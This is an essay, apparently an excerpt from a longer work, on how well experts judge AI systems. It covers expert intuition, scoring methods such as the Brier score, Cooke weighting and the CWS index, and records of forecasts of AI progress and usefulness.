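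The illusion arises because people's confidence depends largely on how well the evidence fits together, even when it is flimsy or repetitive. Suppose a physicist rates 20 of a model's answers, and the errors in any two ratings have a correlation of 0.5 because the same polished style influences them all. The average of the 20 ratings is then about as accurate as the average of two independent ones, since 20/(1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9. But the physicist will probably feel as sure as if all 20 were independent.

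Another cause of false confidence is attribute substitution, in which people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. When people hear that Julie read fluently at age four and are asked to guess her university grades, most guess grades about as impressive as her early reading. The two are only weakly related, so the guess should be much closer to average. Similarly, someone asked whether a chatbot understands superconductivity may instead judge whether it sounds like a person who does.

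Experience can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease he had predicted. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls such settings wicked environments. The physics benchmarks with faulty graders were also wicked, because anyone who used the original marks to learn which answers to distrust would have learnt to distrust many correct ones.

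One-sided feedback is a more common problem. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, give the example of managers who see how the people they hired turn out, but not the people they rejected. Such managers can't tell whether their way of choosing works.

An expert's sense that something is wrong deserves more weight than the expert's general confidence. Kahneman and Klein regard noticing anomalies as a real skill, because the expert is responding to something in the situation. If a physicist says that the fourth step of a model's derivation looks odd, that step is worth checking, but the physicist's feeling of certainty that the model understands the subject adds little evidence that it does.

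### Professions where experts do well

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that researchers disagreed about experts because they had studied different professions. Those who studied decision-making had mostly chosen fields about human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while those who studied thinking had chosen fields like physics, where the subject matter is stable.

According to Kahneman and Klein's summary of Shanteau's review, experts did well in livestock judging, astronomy, test flying, soil judging, chess, physics, mathematics, accounting, grain inspection, photo interpretation and insurance analysis. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts did poorly. Nurses, doctors and auditors were on both lists.

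*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) combines Shanteau's work with Kahneman and Klein's in a table of the features that separate tasks experts tend to perform well from tasks they tend to perform poorly.

| Experts tend to do well | Experts tend to do poorly |
|---|---|
| The thing judged stays the same | It changes |
| Decisions are about things | Decisions are about behaviour |
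| Experts agree on what they are looking at | They disagree |
| Problems are fairly predictable | Problems are less predictable |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| Tasks repeat | Each task is unique |
| Feedback is available | Feedback is unavailable |
| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible |
| The problem splits into parts | It doesn't |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

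Checking a chatbot's derivation has nearly all the features on the left, while predicting what the chatbot will be able to do next year has most of those on the right. A physicist might do both in one conversation and sound equally authoritative each time.

Kahneman and Klein think most expertise is fractionated, meaning that experts are skilled at some tasks in their field but not others. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable but poor at spotting signs of fraud. Larrick and Feiler point out that a financial analyst can learn to value a company's shares without learning to predict how their price will change. Neither the analyst nor the client can easily see where the skill stops. So physicists' place on Shanteau's list of successes doesn't show that they are good at judging machines that do physics.

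### Why a fluent explanation means less from a chatbot

Teachers ask students to explain things because most people can't explain a proof clearly unless they understand it. Suppose half a class understands a proof, and 80% of those students can explain it clearly, compared with 10% of the rest. A student who explains it clearly then has a 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1) = 89% chance of understanding it.

A language model has learnt from so many clear explanations that it can produce one on almost any subject. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model can correctly apply half of the concepts in a course, and that it clearly explains 99% of those and 90% of the rest. The chance that it can apply a concept it has explained clearly is 0.99/(0.99 + 0.90), or 52%, barely higher than the 50% chance for any concept in the course. The potemkin experiments found a real gap of this kind between defining concepts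 and using them.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) criticises both people who take fluency as proof of human-like understanding and people who conclude that a model understands nothing because it was trained to predict the next word. All these models are trained this way, so the training objective can't show which of them can apply a concept. The paper says current models have substantial "functional understanding" in limited domains.

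A model's explanations can still help people predict what it will do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked people to predict how GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, would answer yes-or-no questions. Participants first saw only its answer to a related question. Their predictions became more accurate when they later saw its explanation too. Since the explanations came second, practice may account for part of the improvement.

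But explanations can also make people trust a model when it is wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people answered questions with a model's help. When the model explained its answers, they tended to be more confident, less likely to ask a follow-up question, and more likely to accept the answer whether it was right or wrong. When the model's answer was wrong, participants got 17% of the questions right if it came with an explanation, fewer than if it came without one.

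*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports that people rated a chatbot's statements about data as much more accurate when code or citations accompanied them. That could be sensible, but only if readers check the citations.

Not every experiment has found an effect on confidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions with advice from an AI system. Some saw an explanation of its verdict, some saw one of its uncertainty, and some saw no explanation. Average confidence was between 5.7 and 5.8 out of 7 in all three groups.

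People's beliefs about a chatbot's mind also depend on things other than its answers. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) compared videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and the companion video changed which mental capacities viewers attributed to the models. Less is known about what happens during a conversation. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) used language models to simulate users. It found that the assistant's style made no difference to how far these simulated users attributed a mind to it, but the results depended heavily on which model simulated them.

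A specialist is probably harder to mislead than these participants, because they can check the explanation instead of judging it by how it sounds. But checking takes effort, and a specialist who gets tired and stops checking is also judging by how it sounds.

### Specialists checking answers in their own field

A physicist who checks a derivation has strong cues to whether it is correct. The units have to match, the result has to reduce to known cases, and each step has to follow from the one before. These cues also work for a machine's derivation, since a sign error is wrong regardless of who made it. Larrick and Feiler describe research in which experts reasoned about physics problems from the underlying principles, while novices went by surface features such as a sloping plane. Reasoning from principles should help specialists notice when a model has used a familiar formula where it doesn't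 apply.

Specialists' shortcuts are less reliable. An examiner who sees a student get through the hard part of a problem will often skim the rest. GPT-5.6-Sol made its mistake with the reciprocals, described earlier, after getting the hard part right, so an examiner who skimmed the ending would have missed it.

Feedback can come within minutes if the specialist can repeat the calculation or run a simulation, but it gets slower and less certain as problems get harder. On TheoPhysEval, some of the experts' solutions were wrong and the model's were right, so a specialist who disagrees with a strong model may need a third way to find the answer, such as a numerical check.

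The specialist's knowledge of a model's behaviour can quickly become obsolete when a new model replaces it, though their knowledge of physics still applies. Someone who has learnt that a model often mishandles boundary conditions may go on checking those after its successor has started making different mistakes.

### Heavy users

People who use a chatbot every day have seen far more of its answers than any examiner. They judge it by its past successes and failures, which may not show how well it will do on other tasks. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of people seeing what a model got right or wrong and judging where else it might succeed. People generalised in consistent ways, but the models' abilities didn't follow the same pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models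 such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the tasks people chose to give them, because their successes had led people to trust them on tasks they were not good at.

An earlier experiment, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), found that people expect an AI system's different abilities to go together, even after seeing that they don't. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose for a human user, and their predictions were closer to people's choices than to the model's. All these models are now obsolete, but users bring the same habit of generalising from people to new models. On the easy problems in *Humanity's First Exam*, the late-2026 models still had nearly the reverse of people's strengths and weaknesses.

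Heavy users get plenty of feedback, but much of it is one-sided. A programmer finds out at once if the model's code crashes, but someone who asks for a summary of a report they haven't read may never discover what the summary got wrong. Users also learn nothing about the tasks they never thought of giving the model.

People can misjudge even how much time AI saves them, which is easy to measure. Participants in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) expected AI help to save an average of 68.5 seconds on short tasks. It saved about 26 seconds on the difficult ones and made no detectable difference on the easy ones. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), which used tasks such as naming five Olympic medallists, also found that people overestimate AI's benefits on simple tasks. These experiments did not select heavy users, who might judge better, and judging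 how much time a system saves is different from judging whether it understands. But they show that using a system doesn't automatically teach people how well it works.

Of the four kinds of judge, heavy users probably lose the most when a company replaces its model, because nearly everything they know is about the old one. A user who keeps a record of checked answers for each version is much better off than one who relies on memory.

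### AI researchers predicting general ability

Researchers who build models know things that outsiders don't, such as how performance changed with the amount of computing power used in training. They learned these cues from machines, so they don't have to assume that cues for judging people also work for models. But a smooth trend in one measure doesn't necessarily show when a model will be able to do a particular job, let alone most jobs.

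Armstrong and Sotala checked predictions of when human-level AI would arrive against their table of task features. The only clearly favourable feature they found was that people expect such predictions to contain errors. Unfavourably, the event was unique and most forecasters would get no feedback. In the 95 dated predictions they collected, experts often differed by fifty years.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. That result is no longer worth citing, because Grace's *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) traced it to a spreadsheet error, and they agreed. Their argument about missing feedback doesn't depend on the spreadsheet.

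Whether an expert's intuition can be trusted depends on how far ahead the prediction looks. A researcher who predicts how a model will do after another week of training finds out in a week whether the prediction was right, and can make dozens of such predictions a year. This practice is a good way to become skilled at predicting training results, but much weaker preparation for predicting when machines will match people at everything, though the researcher may sound equally expert on both. The patterns that the researcher has learnt can also stop holding when new training methods appear.

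### Philosophers judging whether understanding is present at all

A philosopher who says that no language model understands anything, or that some already do, may base that judgment on the model's behaviour, what researchers know about its structure, or thought experiments such as the Chinese Room. The dispute is about whether these cues are valid. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that such disagreements often come more from different assumptions about what understanding requires than from different evidence.

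Some philosophers use research on expertise to argue that philosophers' intuitions are unlikely to be accurate. As Bach describes their argument in *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status*, professionals have developed accurate intuitions only where feedback is clear, reliable and timely. A nurse who expects a heart attack soon learns whether one happened, but philosophers have no similar way to check their intuitions about what knowledge is.

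Bach makes three replies to the argument. First, the studies behind it were about predicting events, intervening in them or sorting cases into ready-made categories, which is not what most philosophers do. Second, many of the studies judged experts against a formula, and philosophy has no suitable formula for this. Third, experts get better at some tasks without much direct feedback, including tasks that are more like building a theory.

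These replies are fairly convincing for a philosopher who separates the different senses of "understands" or finds a hidden assumption in an argument, but less so for one who talks to a chatbot and says it doesn't understand, because that judgment does sort a case into a ready-made category. Training doesn't seem to remove ordinary biases either. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes a study of five moral scenarios in which irrelevant features, such as how a choice was worded, could affect people's answers. By the study's looser statistical standard, laypeople were biased in four scenarios and moral philosophers in three.

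New models can refute a philosopher's claim that no machine will ever do some particular thing, but they don't make the philosopher's distinctions obsolete. So it is most useful to ask philosophers what would count as understanding, and to have others test whether a given system meets that standard.

### Whether experts on AI ever get feedback

Someone could object that none of these people are experts in Kahneman and Klein's sense. Nobody has ever found out whether an AI system really understood something, so nobody has had the feedback that makes intuition skilled.

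The objection is right about conscious comprehension, even when the expert is a philosopher who has thought about minds for thirty years. But it is wrong about specialists who check answers, because they find out whether each derivation was correct and so get the feedback they need to become good at predicting which ones will be. If a claim of understanding implies that the model will solve certain altered problems, they can become good at judging that part of the claim too. Claims about internal models fall in between, because researchers with access to the network can alter its activity and see whether the answers change as they predicted.

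Experts can also create feedback for themselves. Larrick and Feiler compare the best learning environment to a video game, which offers many attempts, immediate results and failures that do little harm. A physicist could take fifty new problems, write down the chance that the model will solve each one, and only then look at the results. A scoring rule turns the forecasts and outcomes into a number, which the physicist can use to check for improvement. When a new model comes out, the physicist can repeat the exercise.

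### A checklist, and one physicist assessed by it

1. What is the verdict about, and could anyone observe whether it is true?
2. Which cues does the expert go by? Ask about particular answers, as the researchers asked the nurses about particular babies.
3. Has anyone shown that these cues go with correct answers in models as well as in people?
4. How many of these judgments has the expert checked, how quickly, and did the checks include answers that had looked fine?
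5. Which version of the model did the expert learn on?
6. Does the verdict go beyond the tasks the expert has practised?

Suppose the physicist who said that a chatbot "really gets superconductors" has used it for six months and kept notes. Nobody can observe whether the model "gets" superconductors, so the physicist restates the claim as "the model's derivations about superconductors are nearly always correct." When asked about particular answers, the physicist reveals a tendency to trust derivations that state their approximations first. That is a reasonable sign that a student's derivation is correct, but nobody has tested whether it is reliable for this model.

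The notes cover 300 derivations. The physicist checked all 45 that looked suspicious and found 18 wrong. Of the 255 that looked fine, the physicist checked 15 and found three wrong. The physicist remembers 21 errors in 300, or 7%. But if a fifth of the derivations that looked fine were wrong, about 51 of them contained errors, which brings the total to about 69, or 23%. This estimate is rough, because three errors in 15 are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 4% to 48% among the derivations that looked fine.

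The company also replaced the model last month, and only 40 of the 300 derivations came from the new version. All of them concerned theory, so they provide little evidence of whether the model can interpret laboratory measurements.

The physicist's suspicions are worth acting on, since 40% of the suspicious derivations were wrong. The claim that the model is nearly always correct is much less well supported, because it depends on derivations that nobody checked. The physicist should have the new version produce thirty more derivations and check every one, including those that look fine.

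## Measuring how accurate an expert's judgments are

If a physicist writes down the chance that a model will solve each of fifty problems before seeing the results, anyone can score the forecasts. The score should reflect both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so when a well-calibrated physicist gives problems a 70% chance, the model solves about 70% of them. Discrimination is the ability to give different judgments to cases that differ. Someone who knows that the model solves half of all problems and says 50% every time has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so their forecasts don't help anyone decide which problems to give the model.

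### The Brier score

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, combines both qualities in one number. It is the average squared error used earlier in the example of the prisoners:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability the judge gave an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. ForecastBench, a contest for human and AI forecasters, rescales the score to make it easier to read. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, always guessing 50% earns 50% on the new scale and perfect foresight earns 100%.

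Suppose two physicists forecast whether an AI model will solve each of ten problems. Both expect it to solve problems 1 to 5 and fail the rest, and both are wrong about problems 5 and 6. The confident physicist gives the model a 100% or 0% chance of solving each problem, while the modest one gives it 80% or 20%.

| Problems | Result | Confident forecast | Squared error | Modest forecast | Squared error |
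|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Solved | 100% | 0 each | 80% | 0.04 each |
| 5 | Failed | 100% | 1 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 6 | Solved | 0% | 1 | 20% | 0.64 |
| 7–10 | Failed | 0% | 0 each | 20% | 0.04 each |
| Brier score | | | 0.20 | | 0.16 |

The confident physicist loses, although the two made the same picks. Certainty reduces the penalty by only 0.04 on each correct forecast but increases it by 0.36 on each wrong one. With nine correct picks they would have tied, and with ten the confident physicist would have won.

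A formula that Allan Murphy, another meteorologist, published in 1973 shows where the difference comes from. It splits the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

The uncertainty, here 0.25, is the score someone would get by always forecasting the overall success rate. The calibration error is the squared gap between each forecast and the share of problems solved among those given that forecast, averaged over all the problems. Discrimination is the squared gap between that share and the overall rate, averaged the same way. For both physicists, the model solved 80% of the problems they thought it was likely to solve and 20% of the others, so their discrimination is 0.3² = 0.09. The modest physicist has no calibration error, while the confident one's is 0.2² = 0.04. The modest physicist's score is 0.25 + 0 − 0.09 = 0.16, and the confident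 one's is 0.25 + 0.04 − 0.09 = 0.20.

Separating calibration from discrimination matters because poor calibration is much easier to fix. With a long enough record of the confident physicist's forecasts, anyone can correct them by reading "100%" as 80% and "0%" as 20%. This method can't fix poor discrimination, because the forecasts don't contain the missing information.

Ten forecasts are too few to tell the two physicists apart. Even if 80% is the right level of confidence, the overconfident one would tie or win about 38% of the time by luck. With fifty forecasts, that chance falls to just under 5%. The physicists also have to forecast the same questions for their scores to be comparable. In a desert where it rains on 2% of days, a forecaster who says 2% every day will score about 0.02 knowing only the average.

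### Weather forecasters and political experts

Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler reported in 1977 that American weather forecasters were very well calibrated about rain. When forecasters gave a 30% chance, it rained about 30% of the time, and most other probabilities were also close. They gave probabilities every day and soon saw what happened, so they had the feedback that skilled intuition needs.

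Political experts did much worse. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) recounts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 experts and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Events the experts called impossible happened about 15% of the time, and events they called certain failed to happen about 25% of the time. On the events they called certain, their Brier score would be 0.25, the same as if they had given each event a 50% chance.

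On average, Tetlock's experts also did worse than simple rules that extended recent trends, and they were hardly more accurate in their own specialities than outside them. So credentials and confidence were a poor guide to who would be right, and finding out required checking the experts' predictions against what happened.

Forecasts can be well calibrated overall but biased on one subject. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) summarises an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. Events happened at roughly the rates the pooled forecasts gave, but forecasts in some of the most consequential areas had systematic errors. A forecaster's good record on elections is therefore weak evidence that their forecasts about AI are well calibrated.

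### Cooke's method of weighting experts

A laboratory that consults several physicists could average their answers or give some physicists more weight than others. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked on technical risks such as nuclear accidents, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who have shown that they know how uncertain they should be. Each expert answers the questions of interest and also seed questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. A seed question might ask how many of forty unpublished problems last month's model solved.

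For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. The true value should have a 5% chance of falling below the low figure, a 50% chance of falling below the middle one, and a 5% chance of exceeding the high one. With twenty seed questions, a calibrated expert can expect about one true value below the low figure, nine between the low and middle figures, nine between the middle and high figures, and one above the high figure.

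Suppose Ana's counts are 2, 8, 9 and 1, and Ben's are 4, 6, 5 and 5. Ben's ranges are too narrow, since nine of the twenty true values fell outside them. Cooke's method measures the mismatch as 2N × Σ s ln(s/e), where N is the number of seed questions, s is the observed share in each range, and e is the expected share. This gives 0.89 for Ana and 16.4 for Ben. Under a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, a calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least as large as Ana's 83% of the time, and at least as large as Ben's about 0.1% of the time.

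The method multiplies this probability by a measure of how informative the expert's ranges are and uses the product as the expert's weight. Narrower ranges are more informative, but even if Ben's ranges were twice as informative as Ana's, his poor accuracy would make his weight about 450 times smaller than hers. In practice, his weight would probably be zero, because the method drops experts whose accuracy falls below a chosen threshold.

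Many experts do as badly as Ben. In 33 studies since 2006, 227 of the 320 experts had accuracy probabilities below 5%, and half had probabilities below 0.5%. But 25 of the studies had at least one expert above 5%.

Weighting experts by performance gave a better combined score than two simpler ways of averaging in 26 of the 33 studies. That comparison is biased toward the method because it used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them. The advantage persisted, however, when researchers set the weights on some seed questions and tested them on others. Practitioners of the method produced nearly all of this evidence.

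Asking experts to rate each other doesn't seem to be a good substitute. In the few studies that tried it, their rankings were negatively correlated with measured performance. General knowledge questions don't work either. In an early study, experts' answers to them did not predict how well they did in their own field. This suggests that seed questions for experts judging AI systems should be about what models can do.

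### The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index

Neither the Brier score nor Cooke's method can score a rating of understanding, because no later outcome shows whether the rating was right. David Weiss and James Shanteau, who wrote the review of professions discussed earlier, used an idea from the statistician William Cochran to propose an index that needs no right answers. They reasoned that an expert should rate different cases differently and give the same case the same rating each time.

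The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, or CWS, is the variation between cases divided by the variation in repeated ratings of the same case. If a judge rates k cases r times each, then:

- variation between cases = r × Σ(case mean − overall mean)² / (k − 1)
- variation within cases = Σ(rating − case mean)² / (k × (r − 1))

Suppose two physicists read four derivations by a model and rate the understanding shown in each from 1 to 10. A few weeks later they rate the same four again, with the notation changed so that they don't recognise them. One physicist judges by how polished the writing is, and the other tries to check the steps but does so somewhat inconsistently.

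| Derivation | Correct? | Ratings by polish | Ratings by checking steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 2, 3 | 9, 7 |
| B | Yes | 4, 4 | 6, 8 |
| C | No | 8, 8 | 4, 2 |
| D | No | 9, 10 | 3, 5 |

The ratings of the physicist who judges by polish have a variation of 21.7 between cases and 0.25 within them, so the index is about 87. For the physicist who checks the steps, the variations are 11.3 and 2, so the index is 5.7. By this measure, the first physicist looks about fifteen times as expert, despite rating the derivations exactly backwards.

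This flaw is serious when judging chatbots, because their style is easy to notice and rate consistently. A low CWS score is still useful, since a judge who gives a derivation 3 one week and 8 the next can't be reliably right about it. A high score only means that the judge is responding to some feature of the derivations. To check whether it is the right one, the organisers could plant errors in a few of the derivations.

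### How far experts agree about research

Agreement between experts is another common substitute for an outcome. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well experts agree on which research proposals are worth pursuing, a skill that is hard to check. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by a language model, with four researchers assigned to each proposal. They first scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

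Before discussion, when a researcher preferred one of two proposals, researchers from the other pair agreed 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% for preferences held with strong confidence.

Discussion alone doesn't explain this result, since agreement across all the revised preferences was only 49%. Strong confidence alone did little better, with 59% agreement before discussion. Agreement clearly beat chance only when researchers were strongly confident after discussion, which was true of just 65 comparisons. Confidence seems to have become more informative once someone had challenged the researchers' reasons. However, the test was whether others agreed, and nobody knows which proposals would have led to good research.

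For their final benchmark of 92 pairs, Baig and colleagues kept only strong-confidence judgments in which a researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other experienced researchers would match these judgments 77% of the time. This estimate applies only to such clear cases, not to research proposals in general. The best AI model they tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the judgments 60% of the time. That result should be compared with 77%, because even a perfect imitation of another researcher might score no higher.

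Agreement between experts is not the same as accuracy. If two experts are each right with probability a and make their mistakes independently, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement of 77% then implies that each is right about 87% of the time, and agreement of 53% implies about 62%. Low agreement can therefore make individual experts look less accurate than they are. If the experts share a bias, such as a taste for fashionable topics, the formula overestimates their accuracy.

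The recorded discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases, they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21%, they weighted importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Another 17% came from one researcher misreading the proposal, and 9% from not knowing about earlier work. Careful reading could have removed many of these last disagreements, but the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, as a commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* pointed out.

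Other studies have found similarly modest agreement about research. *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas* reports that human judges of research ideas were consistent with one another 56.1% of the time, again with 50% expected by chance. Reviewers of finished papers at two leading AI conferences were consistent 66% and 71.9% of the time. An assessment of a model's research ideas is therefore likely to depend a good deal on which expert makes it.

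### Forecasts of AI progress

Benchmark scores provide outcomes against which forecasts can be checked, and several groups have tried to forecast them. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) reports that a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved questions found only weak evidence that forecasters tended to expect faster progress than occurred.

Since then, they have more often underestimated progress. In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score an AI system would reach by mid-2022 on MATH, a set of competition math problems. The forecasters expected about 13%, and the actual score was about 50%.

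In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity and related trends. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of very accurate forecasts, mostly about world politics. So far, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions are known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities these forecasters gave to what happened in AI.

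| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a broad knowledge test | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95, and a forecast of 8.6% gets 0.84. These are very poor scores, but they come from one event, and even well-calibrated forecasters sometimes give low probabilities to things that happen. The same general improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so they are not independent surprises. The groups were also too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology.

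Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a more favourable record. Most of its 421 forecasters were junior people in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were as follows.

| Measure | At time of forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
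| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

OpenAI announced results for its o3 model while the survey was open, so some forecasters had newer starting figures. For example, o3 had raised the FrontierMath score to 24%, which made 40% a much easier guess. The revenue forecast was the furthest off. Its starting figure was out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that with the correct one, even the faster growth rates respondents mentioned would have led to a forecast of only about $19 billion.

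The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has surveyed AI specialists, superforecasters and the public since 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

Some of the panel's forecasts were out of date almost immediately. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five problems out of 15, so the score is only a rough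 measure of the model's ability, but the score was what the panel had been asked to forecast.

In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the length of the longest software tasks, measured by the time a human expert needs, that a model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that one model reached 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey closed.

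Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, followed by AI experts. Todd, who was on the panel, had forecast FrontierMath scores of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, more optimistic than most. The best score was already 94% in September 2026, though part of that rise probably came from Epoch AI correcting the benchmark in June, which raised every model's score.

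The largest forecasting error was in mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers that Todd cites, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of those problems, the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid flow. Most forecasters did correctly expect that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

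Todd suggests two reasons for the low forecasts. In early 2025, it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, and many forecasts fell between the old trend and the new one. People may also misread benchmark curves. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a model that has gone from 2% to 4% should next reach 8%, not 6%. Such doubling has to slow as scores approach 100%, but it makes a large difference at low scores.

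### Judging how much a present system helps

People often make the opposite mistake when they judge how useful an existing system is. In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source programmers to list 246 tasks from their own projects and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%, as METR (2026) reports in a later update.

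The programmers did not notice that AI had slowed them down. Afterwards, they believed it had made them 20% faster, which Dubach (2026) describes as a 39-point gap in perception. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the programmers thought it had taken about 80. They were experts at the work, but nobody does the same task both with and without AI, so they could not make the comparison from ordinary experience.

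METR did not find the slowdown again in a second experiment, which it began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and over 800 tasks. The ten programmers who had also taken part in the first experiment took 18% less time on tasks with AI (with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 newcomers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to record the time spent on each task. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that recent models materially speed up programmers. The 2025 trial is therefore still good evidence that people can misjudge how much AI helps them, but it is no longer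 evidence that AI slows them down.

Forecasters also overestimated AI's usefulness in a biology experiment. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks used in making a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use language models from mid-2025. Beforehand, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists what share of each group would finish all three tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

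| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages represent about five people in one group and four in the other, so the trial doesn't show that the models did harm. But even allowing for chance, the true success rate with language models was probably no higher than about 13%, well below what most forecasters expected.

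Yet experts had underestimated how well models would do on a written test in the same field. In an earlier survey, most experts thought no model would match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Evidently, a model can do well on questions about troubleshooting experiments and still be unable to help a novice complete one.

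The revenue forecasts were too low, and revenue is at least a rough sign that customers find the systems useful, so people do not always underestimate test scores and overestimate usefulness. But someone who hears an expert's estimate should still ask whether it concerns a benchmark score or a benefit to real users, because the likely direction of the error may differ.

### Whether good forecasters are good judges of a present system

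The biology trial comes closest to testing this, because its forecasters had to judge what existing models could do for people. The superforecasters' predictions were the most accurate, while the virologists, who knew most about the laboratory work, were furthest off. But there were only 77 forecasters, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The groups ranked in the same order in more than 75% of the random resamples that Parry and colleagues drew from their data, which is suggestive but far from conclusive.

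In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, superforecasters assigned lower probabilities than the experts did to all four AI results, although the two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions. Neither group's individual forecasters beat the simple rules "nothing will change" and "the trend will continue". Accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with forecasters' views about long-term risks, so it can't show whose long-term views are right.

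Forecasting skill helped in the biology trial, perhaps because experienced forecasters know that novices usually fail at difficult tasks and that new tools often help less than people hope. That knowledge is useful for predicting what share of people will succeed or what share of problems will be solved, but not for finding a sign error in a derivation, which requires knowledge of physics.

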